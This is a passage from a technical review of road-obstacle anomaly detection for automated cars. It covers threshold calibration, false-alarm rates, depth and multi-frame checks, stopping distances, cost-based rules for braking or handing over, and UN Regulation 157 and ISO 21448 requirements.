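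The rest of the fall comes from high scores outside the road area. At the threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels, the DINOv2 version flags 1.81% of the road and, by subtraction, about 83% of everything else.

Missing labels explain some of this. de Martino and colleagues call the labels complete, but Chan and colleagues note that they cover only the obstacles and the road surface. A garden chair on the pavement therefore counts as normal in the full-frame test, although it fits none of the 19 classes and the detector is right to flag it. But missing labels cannot account for 83%, because buildings, trees, sky and parked cars are all known classes and fill most of a German street scene outside the road.

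The version of PixOOD may matter more. De Martino and colleagues' 87.46 is much closer to the score of the variant that models only road and pavement (85.07 on LostAndFound-NoKnown) than to that of the variant with all classes (51.77). They may have used the road-and-pavement variant, which would fail off the road in the same way, but their formula takes the maximum over all 19 classes, so this is only a guess.

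Their railway experiment suggests that whole-frame AP need not be near zero. They trained the same design on railway scenes and tested it on 1,800 frames with artificially inserted obstacles. Whole-frame AP was 43.62 with DINOv2 and 56.75 with DINOv3 at the highest resolution. The obstacles may take up a larger share of those frames, which would make the task easier.

A car can ignore scores outside the road, but then it depends on the road outline being accurate. Suppose the outline wrongly includes off-road areas that cover 1% of a Cityscapes-sized image, or 21,000 pixels. If the detector flags 83% of those pixels, it produces 17,400 false positives, about seven times the number of obstacle pixels in the average frame.

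Varghese and colleagues rely on the outline even more heavily, because SAM 2's road mask also supplies their anomaly score. Their results depend heavily on the prompt given to SAM 2. With a single point at the bottom centre of the image, AP on Lost and Found was 4.48. Three points on the road and two above it raised AP to 24.46, and adding a box around the lower 70% of the image raised it to 71.13. SAM 2 proposes several masks, and the method picks the one with the highest predicted quality among those that cover more than a tenth of the image and touch its lower edge.

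These rules assume a forward-facing camera at an ordinary height. Varghese and colleagues acknowledge that one of the road points can fall on a nearby obstacle, in which case SAM 2 may treat the obstacle as part of the road.

### Choosing the threshold

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) sets out two standard ways to choose a threshold. A designer can fix the share α of normal inputs that the detector may flag, or put a cost on each kind of error, c₁ for a false alarm and c₂ for a miss, and minimise the weighted sum. In both cases the best rule is a likelihood ratio test like PixOOD's, which flags an input x when

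$$\frac{p_{\text{unknown}}(x)}{p_{\text{normal}}(x)} > \tau$$

The threshold τ is the value that lets through a share α of normal inputs, or c₁/c₂ if the designer works with costs.

The penalties for misses and false alarms apply to error rates, so they also have to reflect how rare obstacles are. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, that ratio alone gives τ = 0.0001. But if only one road pixel in a million belongs to an obstacle, false alarms have a million times as many chances to occur, and the threshold with the lowest expected penalty rises to 100.

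Setting τ from costs works only if the score is this ratio. If a network learns the ratio from stand-in objects, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the threshold balances the costs correctly only if real obstacles resemble the stand-ins. For entropy or a maximum logit, c₁/c₂ is not a meaningful threshold.

The benchmarks tune the threshold on labelled obstacles, which a carmaker rarely has in large numbers. Staging a few hundred tyres and crates would also show only how well the threshold works on those objects.

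In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), DeVries and Taylor tried to choose a threshold without labelled unknowns. They used misclassified known images instead. In all their tests, the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect classifications was stricter than the best threshold for unknown images, so it erred on the side of flagging too much. Those tests classified whole images, whereas in a street scene the misclassified pixels lie largely along borders between classes. A threshold strict enough to flag them would probably flag every kerb.

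#### Calibrating on normal data

Normal pixels are plentiful, so a designer can at least control the rate of false alarms. PixOOD's threshold of 0.95 allows a 5% rate, but that is still 41,000 of the 820,000 road pixels in a typical frame. Reducing this to 820 false pixels requires a threshold of 0.999, and the result then depends on the rarest thousandth of the normal patches.

Conformal prediction, a general statistical method, turns such a calibration into a guarantee. It takes n normal examples, sorts their scores, and uses the k-th smallest as the threshold, with

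$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The score of a new normal example then exceeds the threshold with probability at most α. The scores can have any distribution, but the new example has to come from the same source as the old ones.

Published guarantees of this kind for road-obstacle score maps are hard to find, and a rough calculation suggests that useful ones would require a lot of data. Neighbouring pixels share the same asphalt and light, so it is better to treat each obstacle-free frame as one example and use its highest anomaly score on the road. At 25 frames per second, an hour of driving has 90,000 frames, so one false alarm per hour means α = 1/90,000. The formula then requires at least 89,999 calibration frames, because with fewer, k exceeds n and no threshold qualifies.

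Consecutive frames are nearly identical, however, so an hour of video provides far fewer than 90,000 separate examples. It is cleaner to treat each hour as one example. To guarantee at most a 1% chance of a false alarm in a new hour, the designer needs at least 99 separate obstacle-free hours, all recorded in the conditions in which the car will drive. If the calibration drives were all dry, the guarantee doesn't hold in rain.

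Even a valid guarantee on false alarms doesn't limit how many obstacles a detector misses. A detector that gave every pixel the same score would meet the guarantee because it would never raise a false alarm.

Limiting misses requires real unknown objects. *DualMem* (2026) sets such a limit for detectors that propose whole objects instead of scoring pixels. It filters out proposals that look like false alarms, and it sets the filter's threshold on held-out unknown objects so that the filter discards at most a chosen share of them. On test images, the limit held for two of the three detectors it was applied to and failed for the third. According to the paper, the limit can fail whenever the calibration and test data differ. On the road, they usually will.

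#### Narrow score ranges

Some detectors work only within a narrow range of thresholds, and you can't tell which ones from their AP. Suppose one detector gives road pixels 0.01 and obstacles 0.03, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both have a perfect AP. If wet asphalt raises the road scores by 0.02, the first detector flags the road as an obstacle at its old threshold, while the second still separates the two at almost any threshold that worked before.

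The best threshold also depends on whether the goal is to label pixels or detect whole objects. For plain softmax on the obstacle track, Chan and colleagues found that the thresholds with the best pixel F1 and the best object-level results differed by 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Varghese and colleagues use a fixed threshold of 0.5 on every dataset. They justify this by noting that nearly all their scores lie close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold changes little. This makes the alarm stable, but it also means that lowering the threshold rarely recovers a missed obstacle. If SAM 2 confidently mistakes a plank for road, the plank scores near 0 and is still missed at a threshold of 0.3.

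### From flagged pixels to objects

Joining neighbouring flagged pixels can split one object or merge several. A crate whose front resembles asphalt may be flagged only along its top edge and shadow, as two regions each too small to count. Two boxes with a few flagged pixels between them become a single region. *UGainS* (2023) addresses merging by using the uncertain regions to guide a general segmentation model, which outlines each object separately.

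Such a second model can also clean up ragged outlines, but Shoeb and colleagues note that it cannot find an object that the first detector missed. It also adds the delay that *LARAD* was designed to avoid.

The next step, dropping small components, removes most false alarms on LostAndFound-NoKnown, as it does on the obstacle track. For plain softmax, it cut false components from about 30 per frame to roughly one every two frames.

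One false component every two frames would still mean about a dozen a second at 25 frames per second, so more checks are needed. Varghese and colleagues report what each of their steps adds on two datasets, Lost and Found and Street Obstacle Sequences (SOS), a set of 20 real videos with 13 types of object on the road. The steps in the table are cumulative.

| Step | Mean F1, SOS | Mean F1, Lost and Found |
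|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5, components inside the slightly widened road | 2.93 | 48.87 |
| Drop components of 500 pixels or more that touch the lower image edge | 2.91 | 49.14 |
| Drop components under 200 pixels | 23.02 | 48.89 |
| Drop components level with the road | 33.65 | 49.58 |

The lower-edge rule removes the car's own bonnet, which looks nothing like road. As written, it would also remove a large obstacle directly in front of the bumper. The size limit has a more serious drawback. Although it helps most on SOS, it slightly lowers the result on Lost and Found, where many obstacles are small.

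A fixed minimum component size in pixels limits the distance at which an obstacle can be detected. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a cube 20 cm wide covers (400/d)² pixels at a distance of d metres, which drops below 200 pixels beyond 28 metres and below 50 pixels beyond 57 metres. On a flat road, a component's distance can be calculated from how far below the horizon it lies, so the minimum could be lowered for more distant components. A small component near the horizon would then count as a possible obstacle, while one of the same size just ahead of the car would count as noise. This would cause more false alarms in the distance, where the road texture is hardest to read.

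### Checking depth

Manhole covers, painted markings and shadows survive a size limit. They differ from obstacles in being flat, which a single camera can sometimes detect. Varghese and colleagues use Depth Anything V2, a network that estimates relative depth from one image, and compare each component with the road right around it:

1. Scale the depth map so that it runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for closer points.
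2. Widen the component by a fixed number of pixels, keep only the part of the new margin that lies on the road, and call this the ring.
3. Take the median depth of the component and the median depth of the ring.
4. Drop the component if the two differ by less than 0.001.

The ring is needed because depth changes steadily along the road. Even a distant painted line would differ greatly from the average depth of the whole road, just as a crate would.

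If the depth map is proportional to one over the distance, the camera sits 1.25 metres above a flat road, and the nearest visible road is 4 metres away, each pixel row changes the scaled depth by 0.0016, which is more than the limit of 0.001. A manhole cover therefore passes as an obstacle if the middle of its ring lies a single row above or below the middle of the cover, which can easily happen with a lopsided shadow or a cover at the edge of the lane. The check removes only flat components with a nearly symmetrical ring.

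Upright obstacles should pass the check by a wide margin. Under the same assumptions, a 20 cm cube 50 metres away differs from its ring by about 0.006. That holds only if the depth network resolves the cube, which is eight pixels high at that distance. If the network smooths the cube into the road, the difference disappears and the check deletes a correct detection.

The check also removes objects that really are flat. Varghese and colleagues accept this, arguing that flat debris is usually less dangerous than something that sticks up. This is reasonable for a sheet of cardboard, but less so for a steel plate with a sharp edge.

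The depth check raised mean F1 by more than ten points on SOS but hardly helped on Lost and Found. On the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, the full method reached an AP of 51.3, an FPR95 of 3.8% and a mean F1 of 43.2, although no part of it was trained on street scenes for this purpose. PixOOD, which also needs no examples of unknown objects but does learn from Cityscapes, has a much higher AP of 88.9 on that track and a mean F1 of 50.8. On the anomaly track, where objects can be anywhere, the full method's AP was 14.6, about that of a random score, as expected because it scores everything except road as suspicious.

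### Confirming over several frames

Noise tends to vanish in the next frame while an obstacle stays, so requiring detections in several frames reduces false alarms. Suppose noise appears at a given spot in 1% of frames and the detector finds a real obstacle in 70% of frames, both independently from frame to frame. Requiring three detections in a row cuts the chance of a false alarm at that spot to one in a million, but catches the obstacle only 34% of the time. Requiring detections in at least three of five frames catches it 84% of the time, with a false alarm chance of about one in 100,000.

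False alarms in consecutive frames are not always independent. A manhole cover that looks strange in one frame looks just as strange in the next, so confirmation across frames does little against it. Confirmation works against flicker, but persistent false alarms have to be handled by the depth check or a better score.

To confirm a component, the car also has to recognise it from one frame to the next. Varghese and colleagues match components by how much they overlap and accept a new object only after it appears in consecutive frames. Their tracking was poor. On SOS, its accuracy was −0.032, where 1 is perfect and a negative value means more errors than objects to track. Matched objects were on average 86 pixels from their true positions. On a second set of videos, with dogs, rolling balls and skateboards, the average distance was 408 pixels. They present the tracking only as a first baseline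 and say that fast objects move too far between frames to overlap.

The same can happen when only the car moves. With the camera 1.25 metres above the road and the car at 100 km/h, the 20 cm cube at 50 metres moves down the image by about one pixel per frame at 25 frames per second. Its outlines in consecutive frames overlap almost completely. SOS has labels for only every eighth frame, about three per second. Between labelled frames, the cube's lower edge moves from 50 to 61 pixels below the horizon, and the two outlines no longer touch. A bump can have a similar effect even at a high frame rate, since tilting the camera by 0.2 degrees shifts the image by seven pixels.

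A network that processes several frames at once could avoid explicit matching. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* compared such networks with single-frame detectors on four video datasets. The best video method, CC-SAM2, keeps SAM 2 frozen and adds a small part that scores the known classes. It had the lowest FPR95 on all four datasets. On SOS, for example, its FPR95 was 3.69%, compared with 7.67% for RbA, the best single-frame method.

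The result reverses when whole objects are scored. On Lost and Found, the video method CC-SAM2 had a mean F1 of 14.7, while EAM, which sees one frame at a time, had 46.7. CC-SAM2 did best overall only on the longest videos, which come from China, average almost 1,200 frames, and show cones, poles, tricycles and dustbins. Even there, its AP was 2.13 and its mean F1 was 0.48, so no method in the test could have been used for an alarm.

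The paper also measures how steady the detections are. It takes the pixels that belong to an obstacle in every frame of a clip, computes the share that the detector flags in every frame, and combines this with the same figure for the background so that a detector cannot score well by flagging everything. On SOS, the maximum logit of a single-frame network reached 60.2 and CC-SAM2 only 43.3, which weakens the case that steady detections need a video network. The measure leaves out any obstacle that shares no pixels between the first and last frame, which can happen when the obstacle is small and the car approaches it quickly.

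Giving CC-SAM2 more input frames did not help either. Its AP on SOS fell from 65.3 with two frames to 42.6 with four and 16.9 with eight. The paper suggests that frames a third of a second apart have too little in common, and that more frames would help on video with a higher frame rate.

### Size, distance and time

An alarm has to come early enough for the car to stop. For a car with speed v, a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, the stopping distance is

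$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At distance d, an object of height h appears f·h/d pixels high, where f is the focal length in pixels. The table assumes a delay of 0.5 seconds, braking at 6 m/s², f = 2,000 and an object 20 cm high. The last column gives the object's height in pixels after the image is shrunk from 2,048 to 640 pixels wide.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Height in the full image | Height at 640 pixels wide |
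|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 17 pixels | 5.4 pixels |
| 100 km/h | 78 m | 5 pixels | 1.6 pixels |

At 50 km/h and full resolution, the object is a little larger than one of DINOv2's 14-pixel patches when the car has to start reacting. At 100 km/h it fills about 13% of one patch, and the rest is asphalt. In the smaller image it fills little more than 1% of a patch, so a detector is unlikely to find it.

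The size limits make this worse by delaying the alarm. At 78 metres the object covers 26 pixels, so even the benchmark's 50-pixel limit removes it. The object passes that limit at 57 metres, too late for the car to stop, and the car hits it at about 58 km/h. With the 200-pixel limit of Varghese and colleagues, the alarm comes at 28 metres and the car hits the object at about 88 km/h. If the car is driving at 50 km/h, both limits let the object through early enough for the car to stop.

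Detection also has to be fast, and de Martino and colleagues have made PixOOD much faster. The original version computed its final score on the CPU and took about 235 milliseconds per frame on the Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded board from Nvidia, with images 640 pixels wide. De Martino and colleagues moved this step to the GPU. For each class, they computed the scores in advance on a 200 by 200 grid of logits and prototype distances, so the car only has to look them up. After they also compiled the whole network for the board, a frame took 13 milliseconds, or 75 frames per second, three times their target of 25.

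The 75 frames per second and the AP of 87.46 come from different set-ups. The speed is for 640-pixel images with the network trained on railway scenes, and it excludes loading and preparing the image. The AP is for Lost and Found at full resolution. On the railway images, the DINOv2 version's AP was 39.5 at 640 pixels and 46.8 at 896 pixels, and the board ran at 35.5 frames per second at the larger size.

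Full resolution would be much slower. Going from 640 to 896 pixels doubled the number of patches and roughly doubled the time. A Lost and Found frame at full size has about 10,700 patches, four times as many as the railway frame at 896 pixels. If time keeps growing in proportion to the number of patches, the board would need about 114 milliseconds per frame, or 9 frames per second. Waiting for three frames in a row would then take almost half of the 0.5 seconds, compared with 80 milliseconds at 25 frames per second.

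But a car does not need full resolution everywhere. On a flat road, the stretch between 30 and 90 metres ahead fills only about 56 rows of the full image. A strip of 140 rows, which leaves room for hills and bumps, has around 1,460 patches, not many more than a whole railway frame at 640 pixels. The board could process this strip at full resolution in about 15 milliseconds and scan the nearby road in a smaller image. A 20 cm object at 78 metres would still be smaller than a patch, so the strip would have to be enlarged or come from a second camera with a longer lens. Someone would also have to test whether a network trained on whole street scenes still recognises the road when given only a narrow strip of the image.

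## Whether an alarm should make the car slow, stop or hand over

The argument for letting an alarm control the car has five premises:

1. The alarm fires when an unknown object lies in the car's path.
2. It seldom fires otherwise.
3. It comes early enough for the car to respond.
4. The response is safer than driving on.
5. If the car hands over control, a person can take over in time.

Benchmark results bear only on the first three premises. The best detectors catch 95% of obstacle pixels on benchmark roads while flagging about 0.1% of the normal road, but they miss many objects on unfamiliar roads. The benchmarks don't measure how often an alarm fires on an empty road, because they count false pixels and components, not false alarms per kilometre. A 20 cm object triggers an alarm in time at 50 km/h but not at 100 km/h. The other two premises depend on what the car does after the alarm, so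 even a perfect benchmark score would not settle them.

### Weighing a false alarm against a collision

Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm that the response averts if it is, and C the cost of the response if it isn't. Responding is better than driving on if

$$p\,H > (1-p)\,C, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

The numbers in this example are invented. A car meets one real obstacle per 10,000 km, and its detector detects 95% of them. It also raises one false alarm per 100 km. Over 10,000 km, the detector raises on average 0.95 real alarms and 100 false ones, so about 0.9% of alarms are real. A collision counts as a loss of 100 units.

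| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Harm averted if it is real | Share of alarms that must be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | 0.2 | 50 | 0.4% |
| Hard stop | 2 | 100 | 2.0% |
| Hard stop in fast, dense traffic | 10 | 100 | 9.1% |

When 0.9% of alarms are real, slowing down is better than driving on, but a hard stop is not. A hard stop is better than slowing down only if at least 3.5% of alarms are real, because it adds a benefit of 50 when the alarm is real and a harm of 1.8 when it is false. Slowing down is worthwhile if false alarms come less often than once every 42 km, but stopping is the best response only if they come less often than once every 380 km.

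The 0.9% of alarms that are real is an average, and a car can do better by using each alarm's score. Suppose that 10 of the 100 false alarms have high scores, and so do 0.75 of the 0.95 real ones. Then 7% of the high-scoring alarms are real, which is enough for a hard stop. Only 0.2% of the others are real, so the car should ignore them. A designer can therefore set one threshold for slowing and a higher one for braking hard, but needs real obstacles to measure what share of alarms at each score is real.

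Slowing prevents more harm when the car has more distance left to brake. Suppose the alarm comes 57 metres before a 20 cm object, the distance at which the object first covers 50 pixels. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² then stops a car travelling at 50 km/h just in time. At 100 km/h, the same braking removes only 22% of the harm, assuming that harm grows with the square of the impact speed. Slowing is then worthwhile only if at least 0.9% of alarms are real. That is almost exactly the share in the example, so even this mild response is barely justified on a motorway.

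Collisions with debris vary widely in severity. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, cite American figures for 2011 to 2014, when debris contributed each year to more than 50,000 crashes, 10,000 injuries and 125 deaths. That is about one injury for every five crashes and one death for every 400. Assigning every collision the same penalty of 100 ignores this variation, which produces some of the hardest cases.

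### Four hard cases

A detector should flag an empty carton, since it fits none of the known classes, but braking hard for it gains nothing. An anomaly score measures how unfamiliar something looks, not how heavy it is. The decision rule must therefore count an alarm as real only if the object would do harm. If two thirds of the obstacles in the example were cartons and plastic bags, only 0.3% of alarms would be real, and even slowing would not be worthwhile.

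If the harm of hitting a person lying on the road is set at 10,000 instead of 100, a hard stop is justified once at least one alarm in 5,000 is for a person. In the example, that would happen if one in 40 real alarms were for a person the ordinary pedestrian detection had missed, and the earlier conclusion against hard stops would then be wrong. The right response can therefore depend on how often a very rare event happens, which is the number a carmaker is least likely to know.

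A stationary car in a fast motorway lane is itself an obstacle, so a false alarm that stops the car does more harm there. The harm also depends on how the car stops. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists while the driver may do something else. It classes braking harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, after which the system keeps running and the car can drive off again on its own. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, however, the system switches off, the car may not move without manual input, and the driver must restart the vehicle before using the system again. A false alarm may therefore delay the car by a few seconds if it triggers emergency braking, but it ends the automated trip if it triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre.

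Braking hard for an alarm can cause a collision with a car close behind. Suppose two cars travel at 100 km/h, the second 22 metres behind the first, and the second driver takes 1.2 seconds to react. If both brake at 6 m/s², the second car hits the first at a relative speed of about 26 km/h. If the first car brakes at only 2 m/s² and the second then brakes at 4 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 3 metres and the cars don't collide. The regulation requires the car to avoid a collision if it can do so safely "without causing another one". A system that brakes hard on a weak alarm without checking its rear sensors would have trouble meeting that requirement.

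Steering around the object avoids some of these problems. The regulation allows a car to move partly into the next lane if a full lane change isn't possible, but the car should aim to add no more than 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration. Moving one metre sideways then takes at least two seconds, or 56 metres at 100 km/h. Half a second for the system to respond brings this to about 70 metres, so the 57 metres in the example are again too short.

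### Making each alarm more likely to be real

Restricting alarms to objects that matter for driving raises the share of alarms that are real. In *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) multiply each pixel's anomaly score from a detector such as RbA by a road mask, which is 1 on the road and 0 elsewhere. Like any predicted road outline, the mask can have a hole where the obstacle is.

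Zheng and colleagues try to fill such holes by shrinking the mask and then expanding it by the same amount. In that order, the two operations remove small islands of road but never fill a hole, because the result cannot extend beyond the original mask. Expanding first would fill them, so the paper may have the order reversed. A later step combines the masked score with the original one to keep objects that extend beyond the road, and this may also recover an obstacle that the mask has deleted.

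The road is still wider than the car's path. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) compute a smaller safe zone from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions. If such a zone covered a third of the road and false alarms were spread evenly, the hypothetical car would have one false alarm per 300 km, and 2.8% of its alarms would be real. A hard stop would then be better than driving on, but still not better than slowing. However, a deer standing at the verge would not trigger an alarm until it stepped into the zone.

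A second sensor can help more. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and a stereo camera computes it from two views, so either can check whether something rises above the road where the anomaly score is high. If lidar confirmed 80% of the real alarms in the example and 5% of the false ones (also invented numbers), 13% of confirmed alarms would be real, enough for a hard stop even in dense traffic. But a car that acted only on confirmed alarms would respond to 76% of obstacles instead of 95%, so it is better to slow when the anomaly score raises an alarm and brake hard if the second sensor confirms it. Published results give only a rough idea of how reliable this check would be. In the lidar recordings of Nekrasov and colleagues, a few dozen of the roughly 100,000 points in a scan belong to unknown objects. The best of five methods reached an AP of only 5.17, and one network confidently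 labelled a chair as a vehicle. The test also stopped at 50 metres, although the labels extend to 150. A cross-check could work much better, though, because checking one flagged spot is easier than finding unknown objects from lidar alone. Mu, Gu and colleagues (2026) had more success with stereo images in *DDStereo*. Their network looks for anything that stands out in depth, whatever its class, and reached an AP of 74 for three-dimensional boxes around 58 kinds of object absent from its training. It took 24 milliseconds per frame on a desktop graphics card. A box counted as correct at an overlap of only 25%, which is lenient but sufficient for confirming an alarm.

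### Handing over to a person

Under UN Regulation No. 157, the car must issue a transition demand, a request that the driver take over, as soon as it detects an unplanned event such as a load falling from a truck. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver has not taken over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. It stops in the safest place it can reach, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s².

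| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Distance to stop at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

The table assumes the car keeps its speed while it waits for the driver, although the regulation allows it to slow down. A 20 cm object 278 metres away is about 1.4 pixels high in a full-resolution image, so no camera-based alarm will come that early. If the alarm comes at 57 metres, a driver travelling at 100 km/h has about two seconds before reaching the object.

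The driver may also be watching a film when those two seconds begin. The regulation requires the car to check that the driver is available, but two signs within the last 30 seconds, such as a blink and a head movement, are enough. Looking at the road is a separate criterion that matters when the driver takes hold of the wheel. The ten seconds are the minimum time the car must keep driving, not a measure of how long people need to understand a situation they haven't been watching. In any case, a person cannot take over in time for an obstacle that a camera has only just detected.

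Under the regulation, the system keeps driving during the transition phase, and it must be able to stop for a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates. If a load falls from a truck, the car has to brake or steer by itself, and the handover is for what happens afterwards. The car also has to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which it can detect obstacles. If the 20 cm object counted as blocking the lane and the alarm came at 57 metres, a car that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 5 m/s² could drive at no more than about 77 km/h.

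A handover makes more sense when the whole scene is unfamiliar. Bad weather is also on the regulation's list of unplanned events, and it usually develops over minutes. Density scores, which react strongly to unfamiliar scenes, could supply the signal. The car could then slow down and ask the driver to take over while the road ahead is still clear. These requests should be rare, because at one false alarm per 100 km, a car at motorway speed would ask its driver to take over unnecessarily about once an hour, and drivers might well learn to ignore it.

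The minimal risk manoeuvre is no better suited to a single obstacle, because the car can skip the ten-second wait only after a severe failure, such as a loss of power. A segmentation network labelling a tyre as road does not count as a severe failure, because the camera, computer and software are all working as designed.

### What the safety rules ask about unknown hazards

Road-vehicle safety standards make the same distinction. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, because the function has limits or meets a situation its designers did not foresee. It classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. A manufacturer has to make the known hazardous scenarios safe, search for unknown ones, and give evidence that the risk from any it has not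 found is acceptably low.

Test driving alone cannot provide this evidence. Aslam and colleagues cite an estimate that validating a function such as motorway driving could take more than 6.62 billion kilometres of tests. They also object that both standards assume complete specifications, while nobody can specify, pixel by pixel, what a pedestrian looks like in every posture and light.

An anomaly alarm can reduce the harm from an unknown hazard, and it can also trigger a recording of the scene so that engineers can add the hazard to the known ones. However, the car will not record objects that the detector misses, such as those that blend into the road. A manufacturer that counted recorded anomalies would therefore underestimate the hazards that matter most, unless it also recorded drives at random or collected every case in which a driver braked and the system did not.

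The newest UN rules take a similar approach. In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that manufacturers must run audited safety processes, carry out credible tests, provide structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor it in service. The rules consist of a global technical regulation and a UN Regulation for the approval of vehicles. Both rely more on this evidence and monitoring than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated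 Driving Systems* (2026).

A draft amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table of the global regulation and kept 4 m/s² as a deceleration threshold. The new wording names a condition instead of a manoeuvre, which may leave more room for responses other than a stop.

With the shift away from fixed tests, a manufacturer that relies on an anomaly alarm has to argue that the alarm leaves no unreasonable risk. The alarm's average precision (AP) on the obstacle track provides little evidence for this. The manufacturer needs the quantities in the decision rule, above all the number of false alarms per kilometre and the share of dangerous objects that the alarm misses. In-service monitoring could measure the false alarm rate fairly quickly.

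### Tests with a braking system

Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, studied how an alarm and an emergency brake work together. Their system runs two networks on one small embedded computer. YOLOv7-tiny looks for vehicles and pedestrians, and an autoencoder judges whether the whole image is unlike the training images. The car brakes if either responds. Its risk is a weighted sum,

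$$R = 3\,P(\text{missed hazard}) + 1\,P(\text{needless stop}),$$

because a missed hazard can mean a head-on collision and a needless stop can mean a blow from behind. The images came from a driving simulator, with ten levels of artificial rain. Yuhas and Easwaran treated everything above 10% rain as unfamiliar.

The two networks share a processor. Larger input images make each network more accurate but slower, and a network that misses its 250-millisecond deadline produces no output. Yuhas and Easwaran therefore searched for the best image sizes and thresholds for both networks together. The best combination reduced YOLO's input from 192 to 160 pixels on a side to free processor time for the autoencoder, and it cut the risk from 0.6337 to 0.2104 with the same load on the processor. This is a 67% reduction; the 42.3% they report is the absolute difference between the two values. At five decisions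 per second instead of four, they found no combination that the computer could handle.

The remaining risk would be a problem on a real road. More than half of it comes from needless stops, which have a weight of 1, so the car brakes needlessly in more than a tenth of the images. At four images per second, that is at least one needless braking decision every two and a half seconds. Much of this needless braking occurs because eight of the ten rain levels counted as unfamiliar, but rain is a reason to slow down, not to brake hard. With weights of 3 and 1, a hard stop is worthwhile only if at least a quarter of the alarms are real. That is plausible in a simulated town with extra vehicles and pedestrians, but much less so on an ordinary road.

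Yuhas and Easwaran acknowledge that their risk figure holds only if the test images contain the same mix of rare cases as real driving. They also treat successive images as independent, although rain in one image nearly always means rain in the next. Their work is most useful as a warning that adding an alarm to a busy computer can make the existing brake worse, and as a method for avoiding that. It does not cover unknown objects, because rain was the only unfamiliar thing in the images.

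Aslam and colleagues tested an alarm in a real car, a Volkswagen ID.3, in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. Their anomaly monitor runs autoencoder-type networks on images from a front camera. When a person lay down in the car's path, the monitor flagged the unusual posture, triggered an emergency stop and recorded the scene. After retraining on the recording, the network recognised the person as a pedestrian, and the monitor stayed silent. That is the intended result, but the car now depends on its ordinary pedestrian detection to brake, and they report only that the second run produced no alarm and no emergency stop. Recognising the same scene a second time is also weak evidence that the network would recognise other people lying on other roads.

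A second test used disagreement between sensors. Aslam and colleagues stuck a picture of a car on a box. The camera network labelled it a truck, the lidar network found no vehicle there, and the car made an emergency stop when the box entered the safe zone. Stopping was right here because the box was a real obstacle. On the open road, two networks will also disagree about harmless things, and Aslam and colleagues do not report how often.

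One proposed design responds to an anomaly alarm mainly by switching the car from its learned perception to a simpler program, rather than by making an emergency stop. The simpler program groups lidar points and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. The car could then continue at reduced speed or stop in a controlled way, and a remote operator could step in if necessary. This would avoid many needless stops, but the proposal did not include a test of the switch. The simpler program may also not cope with the cases that trigger it, since a person lying on the road does not look much like an upright cylinder.

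Neither study shows how a pixel-level score would perform in a closed-loop test, where the alarm controls the car and the car's braking changes what the camera sees next. Yuhas and Easwaran used recorded clips and a whole-image score, and Aslam and colleagues tested two scenes at car-park speed. The benchmarks that Shoeb and colleagues use to compare pixel scores contain only recorded images. There appear to be few closed-loop results for pixel-level scores on unknown obstacles, and possibly none.

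The false-alarm part of such a test would be quick. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms come less than once every 380 km, the rate at which a hard stop became the best response in the example, a car needs to drive about 1,140 km of obstacle-free road without an alarm. A team could do that in a few days for each type of road and weather. Testing with obstacles is much harder, because at one obstacle per 10,000 km a car would have to drive a million kilometres to meet a hundred by chance. Researchers would have to stage or simulate them instead.
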